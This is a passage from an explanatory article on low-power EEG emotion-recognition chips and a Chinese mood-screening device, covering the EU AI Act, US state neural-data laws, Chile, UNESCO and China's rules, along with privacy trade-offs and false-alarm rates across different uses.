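LogSync measures the strength of brain waves and how closely waves in different regions are synchronized, which spectral entropy doesn't capture. Much of LogSync's efficiency comes from using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 8 by 32, for example, the chip can add their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 5, to get 8, the logarithm of 256. Adding two numbers is harder when they are represented as logarithms, so the method suits calculations with many multiplications.

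The LogSync team has demonstrated emotion classification only on stored human data. The recordings came from earlier psychiatric experiments in which people performed a mental task or watched video clips, and the algorithm could distinguish levels of mental engagement and emotional arousal. In rats, the chip followed brain waves in real time and triggered stimulation at chosen points in the cycle, but those experiments didn't test whether it could recognise emotion.

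The spiking network that An and colleagues ran on DYNAP-SE, a manufactured neuromorphic chip, is a more direct example. They had to reduce the trained network's precision to fit the hardware, and the chip's analogue neurons varied slightly, but the network still reached up to 73.5% accuracy. That result can't be compared with DA-SNN's score on SEED because the task and data were different.

NeuroSEED records using 1.38 microwatts per channel, compared with roughly 1 milliwatt in the headband. It also sends over 500 times less data than ordinary sampling, because it transmits detected spikes instead of the full signal. But the same method wouldn't work directly in a headband, because it relies on the short, distinct signals of individual nerve cells, while scalp EEG is a faint mixture of slow waves.

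The Peking University chip does a different job. It runs models that combine a neural network with equations describing gradual change. A computer solves such equations in steps and has to keep adjusting the step size, since large steps can make the answer unstable and small ones take too long. The researchers explain in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (roughly, "up to 478.18 times faster than a GPU"; 刁, 2026) that the electrical conductance of phase-change memory drifts predictably for a certain time. Their chip represents the step size as a conductance and uses the drift to find a suitable value, which replaces many digital calculations.

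*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that Peking University's chip can reconstruct a brain surface in less than half a second. Each step takes 2.12 milliseconds. DA-SNN's 18 microseconds is much shorter, but that is the time to classify a small set of EEG features, so the two figures don't show which chip is faster. Peking University describes its chip as matching the speed of the human brain, which could wrongly suggest that it reads thoughts or feelings.

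Chips built to detect emotion have existed for several years. *SparrowSNN* (2024), a paper on classifying heart signals, cites a two-channel chip that detects outbursts of negative emotion in autistic children and uses 10.13 microjoules per classification, about four times as much as DA-SNN. If the 10.13 microjoules include the amplifiers and feature extraction, the older chip could still use less energy than a complete device built around DA-SNN.

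### A mood test already in hospitals

Some hospitals in China already use an EEG device that scores depression and anxiety. *杭州造出会“读脑术”的脑机，90秒，读懂你的情绪* (roughly, "Hangzhou makes a 'mind-reading' brain device that understands your emotions in 90 seconds"; 杨, 2026) describes a reporter's test of the device. The reporter put on a headband connected to an instrument with two screens, stuck two gel electrodes behind the ears and listened through headphones to traffic, a crying baby, laughter and other sounds. After 90 seconds, the device gave scores of 48.65 for depression and 49.70 for anxiety, both labelled normal.

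The manufacturer, Hangzhou Haoshi Tianhui Technology, avoids several problems that a DA-SNN headband would face. The person sits still with their eyes closed, the gel electrodes provide good contact, and the test is short enough that battery life is unimportant. The company places electrodes only on the forehead and behind the ears. Its chairman says that signals from the forehead are enough to reflect the emotional state of the whole brain. That is a strong claim, particularly since electrodes there also pick up muscle and eye-movement signals, and the reporter noticed their eyes moving in response to the sounds.

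The device received a Chinese medical registration in November 2025, and its electrodes received one in March 2026. The registered use is to provide information that supports the diagnosis and treatment of mental illness in medical institutions. The company says that schools, the justice system, and leading hospitals in several provinces use the device, and that it has collected data from more than 100,000 tests.

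The registration and the number of tests don't show how often the scores agree with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Researchers could measure that by giving the same people the EEG test and a standard clinical interview, with neither the interviewer nor the machine's operator knowing the other result. They should also compare the device with a short questionnaire, which costs almost nothing.

Accuracy is especially important when schools screen pupils who have not sought help. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils have depression, and the device correctly identifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It would flag 45 pupils with depression and 95 without it, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

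## Where may emotion-reading devices be used?

In the European Union, a doctor may use a headband that infers a patient's emotions, but an employer generally may not use one on staff. California passed a similar restriction on employers in September 2026. Most other laws on brain data deal with privacy and consent, and they restrict workplace uses less.

Most of the uses Neuroscience News lists, such as mental health monitoring and assistive technology, mainly serve the wearer. A monitor could show a patient and their doctor that bad days are becoming more common, and an assistive device could alert a carer when someone who can't speak is distressed. Liu and colleagues cited diagnosing depression and anxiety as a motive for the institute's earlier model.

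The exception is "adaptive neuroergonomics", adjusting work to a person's mental state. It could also help the wearer, for example by slowing a production line when they are overloaded. But the employer usually owns the equipment and could use the same readings to find out who is bored or resentful. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), brain sensors paired with algorithms can already predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break.

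### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, including a manufacturer based in Beijing. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, so it doesn't cover a laboratory prototype like DA-SNN.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from a person's biometric data. The definition depends on the system's purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by arguing that its product doesn't really detect emotion.

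The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Its examples include happiness, sadness, anger and embarrassment, and anger still counts if it is called an "angry attitude". DA-SNN's "positive" and "negative" labels would probably count too, but physical states such as pain and fatigue do not.

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, it doesn't require that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list EEG as a source of biometric data, alongside voice, gait and heartbeats. On this reading, DA-SNN's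 entropy values are biometric data even if no one could identify the wearer from them.

This reading can be disputed because, under an explanatory passage in the Act, the Act's definition should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, which could restore the identification condition. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so judges may eventually have to decide.

### The ban at work and in education

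The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them. It also applies during recruitment and probation, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

The Commission gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition may be unreliable, particularly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. An employee may worry that declining to wear a headband will lose them their next contract, so their agreement is little evidence that they consent freely.

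The Commission interprets the two exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers diagnosis and treatment, and doesn't allow employers to monitor their staff for stress, burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to prevent theft. A company that offered its employees mood-tracking headbands as a wellness benefit would probably break the law.

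Some forms of neuroergonomics are harder to classify. The Commission includes boredom among its examples of emotions, but mental workload is closer to fatigue. The ban would cover a system that detects frustration but might not cover one that measures only how hard someone is concentrating.

### Duties for other uses

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. The Commission's draft gives the example of a smartwatch that monitors the wearer's mood and suggests ways to improve it. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results, and the same reasoning would apply to an EEG headband.

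The Act has an exemption for systems that do minor or preparatory tasks, but a mood monitor is unlikely to qualify because the exemption doesn't cover profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or behaviour.

Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A manufacturer using DA-SNN would find it difficult to argue that SEED's 15 participants represent all potential headband buyers, and an accuracy figure from people whose data the system was trained on would be misleading for new customers.

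These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), because the technical standards that companies need were late. The law firm VdA lists the new dates and notes that the delay doesn't cover the duty to tell people about emotion recognition.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Applies from |
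|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | Suppliers and organisations that use the system | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that a system is reading their emotions | Organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems | Mainly suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under certain other EU safety laws | Mainly suppliers | 2 August 2028 |

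Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A patient and a lorry driver

Suppose a psychiatrist gives a patient with depression a headband to wear at home. The ban doesn't apply, because the patient is neither at work nor in education. The clinic already has to tell the patient that the headband reads emotions, and the GDPR's strict rules on health data also apply. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

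The result hardly changes if the headband reports "probably depressed" instead of "sad". Under the Commission's draft, identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition, but the Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including health. The draft's example is a system that detects early signs of disease from the way patients walk.

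The headband could also be high-risk because it is a medical device. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes a separate high-risk category for products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. Software that helps diagnose illness usually needs such an assessment. The duties for this category start in August 2028, but a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

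Suppose a haulage company gives a driver a headband that detects drowsiness. The driver is at work, but drowsiness is a physical state, so the ban doesn't apply. The Commission's draft uses almost the same example, with cameras instead of EEG, and concludes that the system isn't high-risk emotion recognition. The system could still be high-risk under the Act's employment rules if the company used the readings to compare drivers or decide who gets which route.

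If the headband also detected anger, it would be inferring emotions at work. The company could rely on the safety exception by arguing that angry drivers cause crashes, and the system would then be permitted but classed as high-risk. The company couldn't use the same readings to find out which drivers dislike their manager.

The law therefore treats drowsiness and emotion very differently, although a classifier trained on film clips may confuse the two.

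### Neural data laws in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. A company that sold brain recordings after promising to keep them private would be an obvious target, though one that disclosed the sale in its terms might be harder to pursue.

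Several states have added neural data to existing privacy laws. Colorado did so in 2024, but its definition covers only data that a company uses or intends to use to identify people, so it might not cover a headband that infers mood without identifying anyone. California's 2024 law has no such condition and covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. A California Assembly analysis explains that people can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information to certain necessary purposes. Connecticut's version took effect in July 2026.

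California went further with a workplace surveillance law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data. The law should take effect in January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) has the full text.

It differs from the EU's ban in several ways:

- It covers all neural data, including readings of fatigue or concentration, so the driver's headband would be legal only because the law lets employers use surveillance tools to ensure safety.
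- It has no medical exception. Its definition of a surveillance tool is so broad that it might cover a brain-controlled computer that an employer provides for a paralysed employee, which lawmakers probably didn't intend.
- It exempts some aircraft and defence work where federal rules or contracts make surveillance reasonably necessary.
- The penalty is at most $500 per violation. If each worker counted as one violation, monitoring 200 people would cost up to $100,000, although courts can also award punitive damages.

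Legal scholars disagree with the approach most states have taken. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is not enough. Cameras and microphones can also be used to infer someone's mood, but California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for regulating how neural data is used, partly because broad rules on brain data could obstruct basic research.

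Rules based on the type of data have a practical advantage because an inspector can see that workers are wearing EEG headsets but may struggle to prove what the employer does with the readings. California's workplace law uses both approaches. Its rule on emotions covers cameras as well as headsets, while headsets also fall under its rule on neural data, whatever the employer is trying to learn from them.

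### Chile, UNESCO and China

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023, after former senator Guido Girardi complained about how the American company Emotiv handled data from his EEG headset. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told Chilean authorities to examine the device. Because the case involved a consumer headset, it is a closer precedent for an emotion-reading headband than a case about a medical implant would be.

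UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It also warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation isn't binding, but governments can use it as a model for their own laws.

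China's rules matter most for DA-SNN, because the team works there. Under national ethics guidance from February 2024, brain-computer interface researchers should obtain informed consent, protect participants' data and concentrate on restoring lost abilities. The guidance is more cautious about non-medical uses such as improving attention. To sell a diagnostic device, a company also needs a medical registration like the one the maker of the 90-second mood test obtained.

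China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent and a specific, necessary purpose for sensitive information, which includes biometric and health data. The law doesn't name brain data, but its definition is open-ended and would probably cover EEG that reveals someone's mood.

None of these Chinese rules is equivalent to the EU's ban on reading emotions at work. A 2025 plan from seven Chinese government bodies promotes the brain-computer interface industry and includes safety monitoring for workers in dangerous jobs, such as mining. A headband that reports mood as well as alertness could therefore be legal in a Chinese factory but illegal in a German one.

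### Does processing on the device protect privacy?

A classifier as small as DA-SNN can run inside a headband, so the raw EEG never has to leave it. This is an advantage because raw EEG can contain signs of epilepsy or other conditions that the wearer didn't agree to reveal, and future software may extract more from old recordings than current software can.

It also reduces the amount of data that someone could steal. A headband with 16 electrodes produces about 2 gigabytes of raw EEG a day, while storing one of three emotion labels every second takes about 22 kilobytes. If the headband deletes the EEG immediately, a hacker or a court can obtain only the labels. A United Nations report described in dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) warns that recordings from gaming headsets and wellness gadgets could one day serve as evidence.

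But those 22 kilobytes of labels may be the most sensitive part. An employer would need specialist software to learn much from brain waves, but anyone can understand a log showing that an employee's mood turned negative whenever their manager spoke. Months of mostly negative labels could also suggest depression, which would make the log health information even if no individual label was.

Critics can also argue that constant monitoring is more likely when inference takes little computing power. At one label per second, an eight-hour shift would produce 28,800 labels per worker without a fast connection or a large server. DA-SNN makes such monitoring only slightly easier, because the classifier hardly affects a headband's battery life.

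Deleting the raw EEG also means that no one can check a disputed label later. A worker whose log shows anger during a meeting would have no recording to give an independent expert. The device could instead keep the raw EEG for a few days, encrypted so that only the wearer can release it.

On-device processing therefore protects wearers only if they also control the emotion labels. A headband that shows its owner a weekly summary and sends nothing elsewhere is much more private than one that processes EEG locally but reports every label to an employer. The EU and Californian workplace rules apply to both designs because they restrict what employers may infer or collect, wherever the computation takes place.

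### How errors affect each use

Most flags in the school screening example were false because depression was uncommon among the pupils. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

*p* is the proportion of cases in which the condition is present, *s* is the proportion of those that the device detects, and *q* is the proportion of other cases that it wrongly flags. The table gives figures for a hypothetical device that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

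| Use | Real cases per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing patients whom doctors already suspect of having depression | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| Checking recovering patients each week for a relapse | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Checking each minute of driving for dangerous drowsiness | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

In the first case, an alarm adds useful evidence. But the device still misses 50 people with depression, so a psychiatrist should not treat a normal result as proof that a patient is well.

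The weekly check could be worthwhile even though most of its alarms are false. If each alarm led to a call from a nurse, the clinic would make 67 calls a week to reach 18 people who need help. A typical patient would receive two or three unnecessary calls a year. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each alarm led to a change of medication.

The driver would get a false alarm about every 20 minutes and might soon ignore every alarm. For half the alarms to be correct, the device could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of normal minutes. Designers could make the device wait for several drowsy minutes in a row before it sounds the alarm, but a driver can crash within seconds of falling asleep.

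The main difficulty with assistive technology is that the wearer may be unable to correct the device's mistakes. A carer who relied on a "positive" label could overlook someone in pain. If the wearer can still answer yes or no by blinking or moving their eyes, the device should prompt the carer to ask them.

An emotion-reading device's errors are especially unfair at work because the employer gets the information and the worker is harmed when it is wrong. Anger and hostility are probably rare during a normal shift, so most alarms for them would be false. An accused worker would have to prove what they had been feeling. A more accurate device would raise fewer false alarms, but the remaining ones would be no easier to dispute.
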